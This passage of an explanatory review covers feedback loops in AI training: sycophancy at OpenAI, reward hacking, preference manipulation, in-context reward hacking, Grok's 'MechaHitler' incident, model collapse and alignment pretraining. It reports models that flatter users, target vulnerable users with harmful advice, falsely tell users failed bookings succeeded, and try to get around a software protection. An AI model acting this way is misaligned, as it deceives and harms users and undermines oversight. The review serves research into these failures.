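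The two statements leave some doubt about whether training on thumbs data was new. The first describes it as a regular part of how OpenAI teaches its models, but the second says the April update introduced the data as an additional reward signal. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the data this way before, since it had been collecting them for years. Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the human testers.

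OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. Its first statement had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

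### When approval outweighs accuracy

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how training can make a model sycophantic. Developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement higher. Training the chatbot against those scores then amplifies this bias toward agreement, because agreeing reliably earns a high score whether or not the user is right.

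Some invented numbers show why the weights matter. Suppose that a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight $w$ and the main reward has the remaining $1-w$, the totals are

$$\text{candid: } 0.8(1-w) + 0.6w = 0.8 - 0.2w,$$

$$\text{flattering: } 0.5(1-w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w.$$

Flattery earns the higher reward when $0.6w > 0.3$, that is, when approval has more than half the weight. Below that point, the developer can add an approval signal and see no flattery. A small further increase in the weight, or a change elsewhere that weakens the main reward, can then make flattery appear.

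Now suppose users who have been reading flattering answers come to expect them. Candid answers then seem colder, so their approval falls from 0.6 to 0.5, while approval of flattering answers rises from 0.9 to 0.95. The totals become $0.8 - 0.3w$ for the candid answer and $0.5 + 0.45w$ for the flattering one, so the flattering answer now scores higher whenever $w$ is above 0.4.

| Weight on approval | Candid, before | Flattering, before | Candid, after | Flattering, after |
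|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.740 | 0.620 | 0.710 | 0.635 |
| 0.45 | 0.710 | 0.680 | 0.665 | 0.703 |
| 0.60 | 0.680 | 0.740 | 0.620 | 0.770 |

At the weight in the middle row, 0.45, candor and flattery are both stable points, and which one the developer gets depends on what users have grown used to. Starting at 0.45 would have produced a candid model, but if the developer starts at 0.6, notices the flattery and then cuts the weight to 0.45, the model still flatters because users have become used to it.

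The April episode is evidence only for the first half of this example. Users already liked agreeable answers, and OpenAI's training gave that preference more influence. Nothing in the company's account suggests that users' standards changed in the few days before the rollback. Users' feedback helped expose the problem, even though other users' approval had helped get the update released.

### Sycophancy in later models

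OpenAI trained its next large release, GPT-5, to be less sycophantic. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use, and used that score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. In October, the *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reported a further update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, which cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80%. OpenAI also created a new test for emotional reliance on the chatbot, which it had been researching in April but did not yet check for before launches.

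An engineering solution can greatly reduce sycophancy. But *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, raises the concern that in the longer run, a model penalized for obvious flattery may learn to flatter people in ways they do not notice. It still describes subtler flattery as a large improvement on the obnoxious kind. The risk is greatest if developers measure progress with the same kind of grader they used in training, because the second grader will probably miss the same flattery as the first.

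*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, measured how common sycophancy remains. Researchers used an automated classifier on about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In a typical failure, Claude agreed that the user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against what Claude had told them and 9% when they did not.

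Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship problems that included such pushback, with another copy of Claude grading the answers. To test the new models, the researchers had them continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved in other areas too. Anthropic cautions that many things change between models, so it cannot say how much of the improvement came from this training.

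Sycophancy persists across the industry but has not steadily worsened. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend over time.

Whether companies have a reason to make models more sycophantic depends on how much flattery users want. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time. The version with no special instructions was right 59.6% of the time, and the most flattering version 8.7%. About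 400 people then each used one of the four versions to discuss policy or improve an email. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, although the emails revised with it were no worse.

But the two flattering versions did not get higher ratings than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that users considered a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when it was told to be more sycophantic than usual. People apparently like a somewhat agreeable model, but don't like it more when it flatters them heavily. If so, training on average approval would raise a very candid model's sycophancy to about today's level and then stop raising it. That is reassuring about the average user, though a few users may want far more sycophancy.

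### The incentive to change the judge

In the invented example, flattery scores better once users have got used to it. A training process that can respond to this gain may favour models that change users' tastes, even if nobody intended it. Krueger and colleagues (2020) call this kind of change auto-induced distributional shift and studied hidden incentives for it. In their terms, an incentive exists whenever some behaviour would raise a system's score, and it stays hidden if the training method never leads the system to learn that behaviour.

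One of their test environments was a game that a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating subtracts half a point now and adds a full point on the next move, so a program that always cooperates scores higher in the long run than one that never cooperates. The researchers set up the training to count only the immediate reward. A program that learns only from the current move should not cooperate, and with ordinary training the programs almost never did.

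The researchers then added population-based training, in which copies of the best programs replace the worst, and the programs often learned to cooperate. The reward was the same as before, but a program that had cooperated on its last move was collecting the benefit when the programs were compared, so it was more likely to survive. A standard method called Q-learning could also reveal the incentive, without any competition between copies. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating because its present move was usually the same as its last one and the method could not separate their effects.

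Krueger and colleagues also built a simple simulation of a news recommender. Showing readers an article made them more interested in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. The audience was therefore certain to change, and the experiment tested whether population-based training would speed this up. It made predictions accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further, and the audience typically shrank to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above about 60%, so a developer who tested a weaker version would have missed it.

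The remedy, called context swapping, was to move programs between copies of the environment. It worked in the small tasks because when a program made its environment easier, the next program there, possibly a rival, got the benefit.

A company that tests several chatbots on users and builds the next version from the most popular one is using a process similar to population-based training, but much slower. If each candidate keeps the same users for weeks, a candidate that makes its users easier to please has an advantage. Moving users between candidates every day, a form of context swapping, would remove some of that advantage but make each candidate's long-term effects harder to see. Context swapping also failed in the simulated news recommender, which is another reason not to rely on it.

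### Which preferences should count

Removing every incentive to influence people isn't obviously right either. A good tutor changes what students enjoy, and a therapist may help someone want different things. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asked what an AI system should aim for when its actions affect how people judge it.

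Reinforcement learning, the kind of training that uses reward signals, normally assumes one fixed reward function. It scores each step from the situation $s$, the system's action $a$ and the situation that follows. Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects their judgement. Each state of mind has its own reward function, $R_\theta$. An action can change both the world and the person, according to the probabilities

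$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

In their main example, a recommender can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. Bob hates the idea, so the first recommendation scores −100. But it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who gives every later one +100. Suppose the system tries to maximise the total of Bob's judgements over $H$ steps, each made in his state of mind at the time:

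$$R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H).$$

If doing nothing scores zero, converting Bob gives a total score of zero after two steps and a positive total from the third. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time have roughly this goal, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

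Judging everything by Bob's original preferences, $R_{\theta_0}$, can also lead to bad outcomes, though it seems safer. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned those preferences, the system would keep him one, and would even pull him back if he changed his mind. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he becomes.

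Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible goals and found a weakness in each.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by changing the person into someone easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so any successful persuasion is acceptable |
| The person's at the start | Old preferences can become locked in, or make the person miserable |
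| The judgement the person would have reached without the system | The system cannot help people to improve on that judgement, and can still influence them badly |
| The person's at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Doing nothing is often the only option left |
| The person's at this moment, ignoring the future | Some manipulation pays immediately, and the system is less capable |
| A single standard that someone considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still push the person away from it |
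| Every state of mind the person could be in, none of which may prefer that the system did nothing | If they disagree strongly, doing nothing may again be the only option |

The underlying problem is that the mathematics covers only how the person changes and how they would score the result in each state of mind, not whether the change was legitimate. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with a subject that Bob dreads at school and later comes to love, all the numbers could stay the same, yet most people would approve of the influence. Distinguishing the two cases requires a moral judgement that the reward functions do not contain.

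The comparison covers only eight goals in small invented examples, and it does not prove that no better goal exists. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that acceptable compromises are possible, since people help each other without a complete theory of changing selves. A tutor and a therapy chatbot could also follow different rules about which kinds of influence are allowed.

This analysis suggests that OpenAI's promise to give long-term satisfaction more weight could help in some cases and do harm in others. Clickbait raises today's clicks but lowers users' trust later, and a recommender that counts only the next click will never learn to avoid it. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason. But Bob's case gets worse when the system plans further ahead, because the system then counts more of the high scores that follow his conversion. Carroll and colleagues prove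 this for a broad class of cases in which one action changes a person permanently. If the average score after the change is higher than anything the system could achieve without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change. Measuring satisfaction over months should therefore catch flattery that users come to resent, but it may reward flattery if users come to need it.

### Learning whom to flatter

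In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what training on user feedback teaches a language model in practice. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, and had other language models play its users and rate its answers. They then trained the model on the conversations with good and bad ratings, and repeated the process.

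Within a few rounds the model learned harmful behaviour in all four test settings. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those simulated users rewarded encouragement. It played down the risks of harmful choices that users were considering, and agreed with extreme political views. In the fourth setting the model tried to book tickets, but the booking tool returned an error that users could not see. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

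Not everyone rewards bad advice, so the researchers repeated the experiment about personal problems with a group of users in which only 2% did. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Because it could distinguish the two groups, treating the 2% badly did not reduce the reward it got from everyone else. Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, since a model usually has no information about the particular person who will rate its answer.

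An A/B test that reports averages would be unlikely to detect such behaviour. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the vulnerable 2% raise their approval from 50% to 90% and nobody else changes. Average approval rises by 0.8 percentage points, so the new model looks slightly better than the old one. In the real experiment, standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also missed the behaviour. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the model's scores were indistinguishable from those before training.

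Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed in ordinary safety training data, which barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the data, but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

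The obvious weakness of this work is that its users are simulated, which later studies of real products partly address. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), developers trained a chatbot to get "Love Reactions" from its users. Messages such as "bye, sending love!" had often received them, so the model began saying goodbye more. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with a moderate weight on the reactions and to 2.8% with a heavy one. With the heavy weight, the model sometimes said goodbye over and over. The developers found that trying different weights was an effective way to limit the problem.

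*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes another commercial chatbot, whose developers went further and stopped training it directly on users' reactions. Users tended to press thumbs-up during the pleasantries at the end of a conversation, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up gave high scores to flattery. Users also tended to press the button when they got the final answer but not when the chatbot asked a useful question, so the model scored long answers above questions. The developers still use its predictions to help choose between finished answers, where the predictions can do less damage.

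Neither product is known to have singled out vulnerable users, but real users sometimes give high ratings to answers that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined user feedback on Claude conversations that might weaken users' control over their own beliefs and choices in ways they would regret. Such conversations were relatively rare, but users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to those with moderate or severe potential for this. The ratings alone cannot show whether this is a failure of short-term ratings or whether some people really do want to hand over their decisions.

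### How much chatbots change their users

Changing the judge is a worry only if chatbots can change people in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the best test so far of covert political persuasion, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, some participants received a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others kept the normal chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

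Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question scale, the covert effect was just detectable at 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the open conversation's effect.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants in the covert group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. Another reason is that a passing remark is much less persuasive than a conversation about the subject. Even among people who received the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, and those whose habits gave the chatbot more openings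 did not change their minds more. Participants also became slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this could lose customers.

These results count against the fear that a company could quietly change its users' politics with a few lines of instructions. They are weaker evidence about flattery, which a chatbot can use in conversations on any subject and which gives users less reason to leave than argument does. Velez and colleagues also relied on instructions alone to steer the chatbot, whereas training on feedback can produce tactics that nobody thought to write down. In a side experiment, participants who had to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it became more positive about social media, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later.

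Evidence on flattery itself is mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Everyone first said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot, which offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. The decisions of people with opposite leanings moved closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, though most of the 249 researchers who predicted the result had expected the chatbot to push them further apart. Even a more sycophantic version did not leave them further apart than people who had no chatbot.

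Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, while still learning from the facts and counterarguments in the answers. If that is right, people can adjust to a steady level of sycophancy but may discount too little when it suddenly increases. The April 2025 update brought such an increase, and OpenAI had not announced it in advance.

Longer exposure may affect what people expect from others. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed participants through 12 sessions over three weeks, and its title states the main finding. This is the closest evidence to the change in the invented example, where flattery makes users less receptive to a chatbot's candid answers, but the finding is about how people experience talking to other people. A direct test would have users rate flattering and candid answers before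 and after several weeks with a chatbot that gives only one kind.

Such a test would need a control group, because users change for many other reasons. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compares the requests that people send to a model after release with those in its training data, and finds that they change considerably over time. If ratings of candid answers fell over the same period, the chatbot might not be the cause. To find out, a developer could keep a random group of users on an older, more candid version and compare their ratings with everyone else's. The developer could also have people who rarely use the chatbot judge some of its answers, so that training does not depend entirely on tastes the chatbot may have shaped.

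OpenAI had the data and the engineers to do much of this before April 2025. Outsiders can't see its private conversation logs or decide which users get which model, but they can send a chatbot the same questions at regular intervals and look for changes. Velez and colleagues recommend independent audits of this kind because covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in a chatbot's answers. Auditors would have more trouble detecting the problem in the model that singled out 2% of its users, because they would see the harmful advice only if they wrote to it as those users did.

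## Language models that take in their own earlier output

A language model can learn from people's ratings of its answers, and it can also read the answers themselves. An agent that revises its own work rereads its output within minutes. A chatbot with web search may find its earlier answers within days, once people have posted them online. Training is slower, because text that one model writes may take months or years to reach another model's training data. The speed of this feedback loop largely determines who can notice it and who can stop it.

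### Within a single task

Companies often have a language model improve its work in rounds. The model writes something, gets feedback, and tries again with its earlier attempts in its context, the text it can read while producing an answer. In 2024, Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and colleagues showed that these rounds can act like training on a bad reward signal, even though the model's weights don't change. The model gets better at the stated goal but worse at things that nobody thought to mention. The researchers called this in-context reward hacking.

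Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, give a formal version. A user gives the model an instruction $u$. The model acts, the environment responds, and the model sees the response before it acts again. Let $\tau_t$ be the record of everything up to step $t$, and let $R_h$ and $R_s$ be the scores that people would give that record for helpfulness and safety. In-context reward hacking has occurred when

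$$R_h(u,\tau_t) > R_h(u,\tau_1) \quad\text{and}\quad R_s(u,\tau_t) < R_s(u,\tau_1).$$

A model can change what it writes (output refinement) or what it does (policy refinement). Alexander Pan's team studied output refinement with tweets. GPT-4 wrote a tweet, then repeatedly received its own earlier tweet with an instruction to make it more engaging. Other language models stood in for the audience. The tweets became more engaging but also more toxic, although the instruction did not ask for toxicity.

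A test that scores one reply can't detect this, because the definition compares a later step with the first. The first tweet may be harmless. The instruction is also harmless, so a filter for malicious requests won't flag it.

Policy refinement can go wrong when the environment rejects a request. Wan and colleagues describe an agent that had to delete every to-do item with "Test" in its title. One item was protected, so the deletion failed. The agent then tried to get around the protection by changing the item's status, which the software also blocked. In a related experiment, they varied how many errors the simulated tools could return. GPT-3.5 acted unsafely in 10% of runs without errors and in 32% of runs with up to two errors, so testing only without errors would have missed the increase. With up to three errors, the rate fell to 8%, perhaps because the agent gave up. GPT-4 showed no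 similar increase.

To measure the effect on tweets, Wan and colleagues scored every version with Perspective, an automatic toxicity rater, and compared all pairs of versions from the same run using Kendall's coefficient. This is the number of pairs in which the later tweet is more toxic, minus the number in which it is less toxic, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, if four successive versions scored 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, toxicity would rise in five of the six pairs and fall in one, so the coefficient would be (5 − 1)/6, or 4/6. The "toxicity growth rate" is the share of runs with a coefficient above zero. If toxicity varied at random, the rate would be about 50%.

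| Model | No safeguard | Told to put safety first | With LCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% | 42.1% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4 | 76.0% | 70.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% | 35.0% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 85.0% | 70.0% | 52.6% |

LLM-based Constraint Optimization (LCO) is a proposed remedy that needs no retraining. Before the task starts, the model lists a few safety rules that the user did not state, such as not deleting protected files. At each step, it produces several candidates, merges the safest ones and rewrites the least safe. Another model picks the candidate that best balances safety and usefulness. The agent stops if every candidate breaks the rules.

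With LCO, toxicity rose in about half of the runs or fewer for every model, while engagement kept improving. A simple instruction to put safety first worked better than LCO for two of the four models, but it barely helped GPT-4. In the tasks with tools, LCO cut GPT-4's rate of unsafe behaviour from 22.2% to 7.0% with little loss of helpfulness. Another comparison in the same paper gives 0.7% for LCO with GPT-4, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. However, LCO with three candidates per step raised the number of model calls per task from 4.6 to 24.4 and the average delay from 2.6 to 9.3 seconds.

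The toxicity results may also make LCO look better than it is, because LCO used Perspective's scores to decide which tweets to merge and which to rewrite, and the researchers then measured its success with Perspective.

A judge can also become less reliable during the loop. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Jane Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite college application essays five times, while a second copy of the same model gave scores and advice. They also paid people with a background in the humanities to score the same essays, one at a time. When GPT-3.5 both rewrote and judged the essays, its scores rose far above the human scores, which fell on the last rewrite.

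A copy of the model that saw only one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones, so testing the judge on single essays would not have revealed its inflated scores. The inflation appeared when author and judge shared the same history, and it became statistically insignificant when they saw different numbers of earlier drafts. Jane Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge came to make the same mistakes.

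It is unclear whether more capable models are safer here. GPT-4 inflated its essay scores less than GPT-3.5, but its tweets became more toxic in a larger share of runs. All of these models are more than two years old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

Competition could keep the loop going even if one company restrains its own agent. Wan and colleagues ran four copies of a model side by side and began each new round by giving all four the most engaging tweet from the previous one. Toxicity rose in 69% of GPT-4's runs without a safeguard and in 26% with the LCO safeguard. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised models to win over simulated audiences and found that a 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Such behaviour appeared even when they told the models to stay truthful.

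The company that runs the agent can best observe this loop, since its logs can contain every round. A reader sees only the published tweet, and the developer of the underlying model may not know what effects the agent's output has outside the conversation. The company can also break the loop by limiting the number of rounds, giving each draft to a judge that has not seen the others, or adding a safeguard like LCO. It has less incentive to do so if it earns money from engagement and the toxicity harms other people.

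### Through web search

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that also answers people publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, it posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". CBS News reported that Grok's team deleted several of the posts that day.

xAI's explanation appears in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update accidentally brought back a set of outdated instructions. They stayed in use for 16 hours. xAI then experimented with the instructions to find the ones responsible. The main culprits told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging.

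According to the statement, these lines made Grok reinforce leanings that users had already triggered, including hate speech earlier in the same thread. Grok's replies are part of the thread too, so one bad reply could help produce the next. This resembles the tweet experiment. Grok's stated goal was to "keep it engaging", and real users supplied the feedback. xAI removed the outdated instructions and paused Grok's replies while it fixed the problem.

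But screenshots and jokes about MechaHitler had spread by then. On 15 July, in a statement that Willison quotes, xAI described a new problem with Grok 4, the latest version of the model. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet. Its searches picked up a viral meme in which Grok had called itself MechaHitler, which led to what xAI called "undesirable results".

The instructions that had caused the original posts were gone, but web pages still described the behaviour, and Grok 4 repeated it after searching the web. A tester who asked Grok 4 for its surname before 8 July would have missed the problem, even with live web search, because the meme wasn't online yet. Accurate reporting can also feed this kind of loop, because an article that condemns a chatbot's answer usually repeats it.

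xAI described a related problem with the question "What do you think?" Grok 4 reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject so that it could agree with them.

To fix both problems, xAI changed Grok's system prompt. It told Grok to base its answers on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. For questions about Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences, xAI wrote in the prompt that outside sources on the web and X "cannot be trusted" and that Grok should avoid searching them. xAI later added that this applied "even when asked".

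This repair was quick and easy, but it covers only questions about Grok itself, and it works only as long as the model follows the instruction. It also keeps out true information, and someone who asks Grok what happened in July 2025 has a good reason to want a search. Following the instruction also means relying on what Grok has already learned about itself, which could include the meme if a later version is trained on web pages that contain it.

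Outsiders could observe much of this loop by asking Grok its surname and looking up the meme, but finding the cause was harder. xAI said it published its system prompts so that users could see what it asks Grok to do, but Willison noticed that the line about political correctness was missing from the history of those prompts. Only xAI had the actual instructions and a full record of Grok's searches. It was also the only one that could break the loop quickly, because nobody can remove every copy of a meme from the web.

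### Model collapse

When developers train a model on text from the web, some of that text comes from older models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues warned in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that this could make each generation of models worse than the last. In what they call early model collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the original data, the rare cases far from the average. In late model collapse, the model's output barely resembles the original data and often has far less variety.

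A normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, is enough to show how this works. Draw 100 numbers from one, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw 100 numbers from the new distribution, and repeat. Suppose each fit uses maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. The fitted variance is then the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Because the samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, this estimate is on average 1% too low. Each generation repeats the error, so after $t$ generations the expected variance is

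$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1-\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^t \sigma_0^2 = 0.99^t\,\sigma_0^2.$$

After 100 generations, the variance is about 37% of the original. If the mean stayed fixed, values more than two original standard deviations away from it would fall from 4.6% of the data to about 0.1%. The mean also drifts, because it differs slightly in each set of samples.

The 37% is an average over many runs, and a few runs with high variance raise it. In a typical run the variance falls to about 13%. For the same reason, the common correction of dividing by 99 instead of 100 does not help. It removes the 1% error and keeps the expected variance at its original value, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still tends to zero with probability one. The average stays constant only because an ever smaller fraction of runs has an ever larger variance.

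Rare facts and phrases can also disappear simply because a sample misses them. If something makes up 1% of the data, a random sample of 100 examples has a 37% chance of not including it. A model that only copies the frequencies in its sample will then never produce it, and neither will any later model trained only on that model's output.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a small language model with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned each later model on a full replacement dataset generated by the previous one. The later models still learned part of the task but performed worse on real articles. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data at each generation, performance fell only slightly.

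### Keeping the original data

In the bell curve example, every generation throws away all earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the web is different because old pages mostly stay online when new ones appear. They compared replacing the old data at each generation with adding new data to it.

Suppose that the original 100 numbers stay in the dataset and each generation adds 100 more. At the $i$-th fit, the newest batch makes up only $1/i$ of the data, and the expected variance is multiplied by $1-\frac{1}{100\,i^2}$ instead of by 0.99. These factors approach 1 so quickly that their product never reaches zero:

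$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{1}{100\,i^2}\right)=\frac{\sin(\pi/10)}{\pi/10}\approx 0.984.$$

| Number of fits | Expected variance if new data replace old | Expected variance if all data are kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 98.4% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 98.4% |

By the hundredth fit, the original numbers make up only 1% of the data, but almost all of the variance remains. The original numbers have this large an effect because they were in the data from the start, when each new batch had the most influence.

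Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. If new data replace old, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If all data are kept, each generation adds less error than the last, in the proportions $1, \frac14, \frac19, \dots$, so the total never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, times the first generation's error. They also trained language models with 9 to 125 million weights on simple children's stories. Error on test data rose over the generations when new stories replaced old ones, and stayed level or fell when all the stories were kept.

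Part of that advantage could have come from having more data, so the researchers also tried replacing the old stories with an ever larger number of generated ones. The models still got worse, though more slowly. Even with accumulation, the error of models that generated faces rose slowly, and details such as glasses began to disappear.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled within five generations and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser's team disagreed, because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues consider a catastrophic decline unlikely in practice, but they do expect models to lose some rare cases and variety, and they don't know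 how much. (Schaeffer co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent assessments.)

Real training falls between the two extremes, because developers train on a filtered selection of the available text. Schaeffer and colleagues report that error appears to level off when models train on a sample of accumulated data, but nobody has proved that it must. When several models learn from one another, where a model's data come from matters more than whether the data are synthetic. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows that a model can avoid collapse while training only on another model's output, provided the other model learns from stable sources.

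### Text about misbehaving AI

A new model may learn unwanted behavior even if it captures its training data perfectly. The web contains science fiction about murderous computers, research on deceptive AI and news about chatbots like Grok. A model that learns from this material how AI systems behave may behave the same way when told that it is an AI system. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

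Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most material about AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in difficult situations. In one model's documents the AI systems made misaligned choices, and in the other's they made aligned ones.

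The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two options. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether any effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option before post-training.

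| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that bad examples do harm is limited. Adding them raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% in the matching scenarios and did not raise it in the others. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from a model choosing at random. Removing text about AI had a larger effect, but the filter removed much neutral text along with the stories about evil machines, so the effect can't be attributed to the bad examples alone.

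The good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to the other scenarios and survived post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time in the matching scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. After post-training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But when they added such documents only near the end of pre-training, some of the harm lasted.

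These are small models, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run of each kind. The models were tested on multiple-choice questions, and choosing the right answer is easier than behaving well through a long task with real tools. Adding documents about aligned AI lowered scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points and did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave more broadly.

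The experiment also didn't test the whole loop, because the text about AI that changed the models' choices was synthetic, and none of it reported what an earlier version of the same model had done. It is not known whether coverage of MechaHitler has made any later model worse. The results suggest that a developer could respond to such coverage by adding good examples to the training data, without trying to remove every bad one. This may also work late in training. Models that saw the good examples only in the last 1% of pre-training chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for models that saw them throughout.

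### Traits in apparently unrelated data

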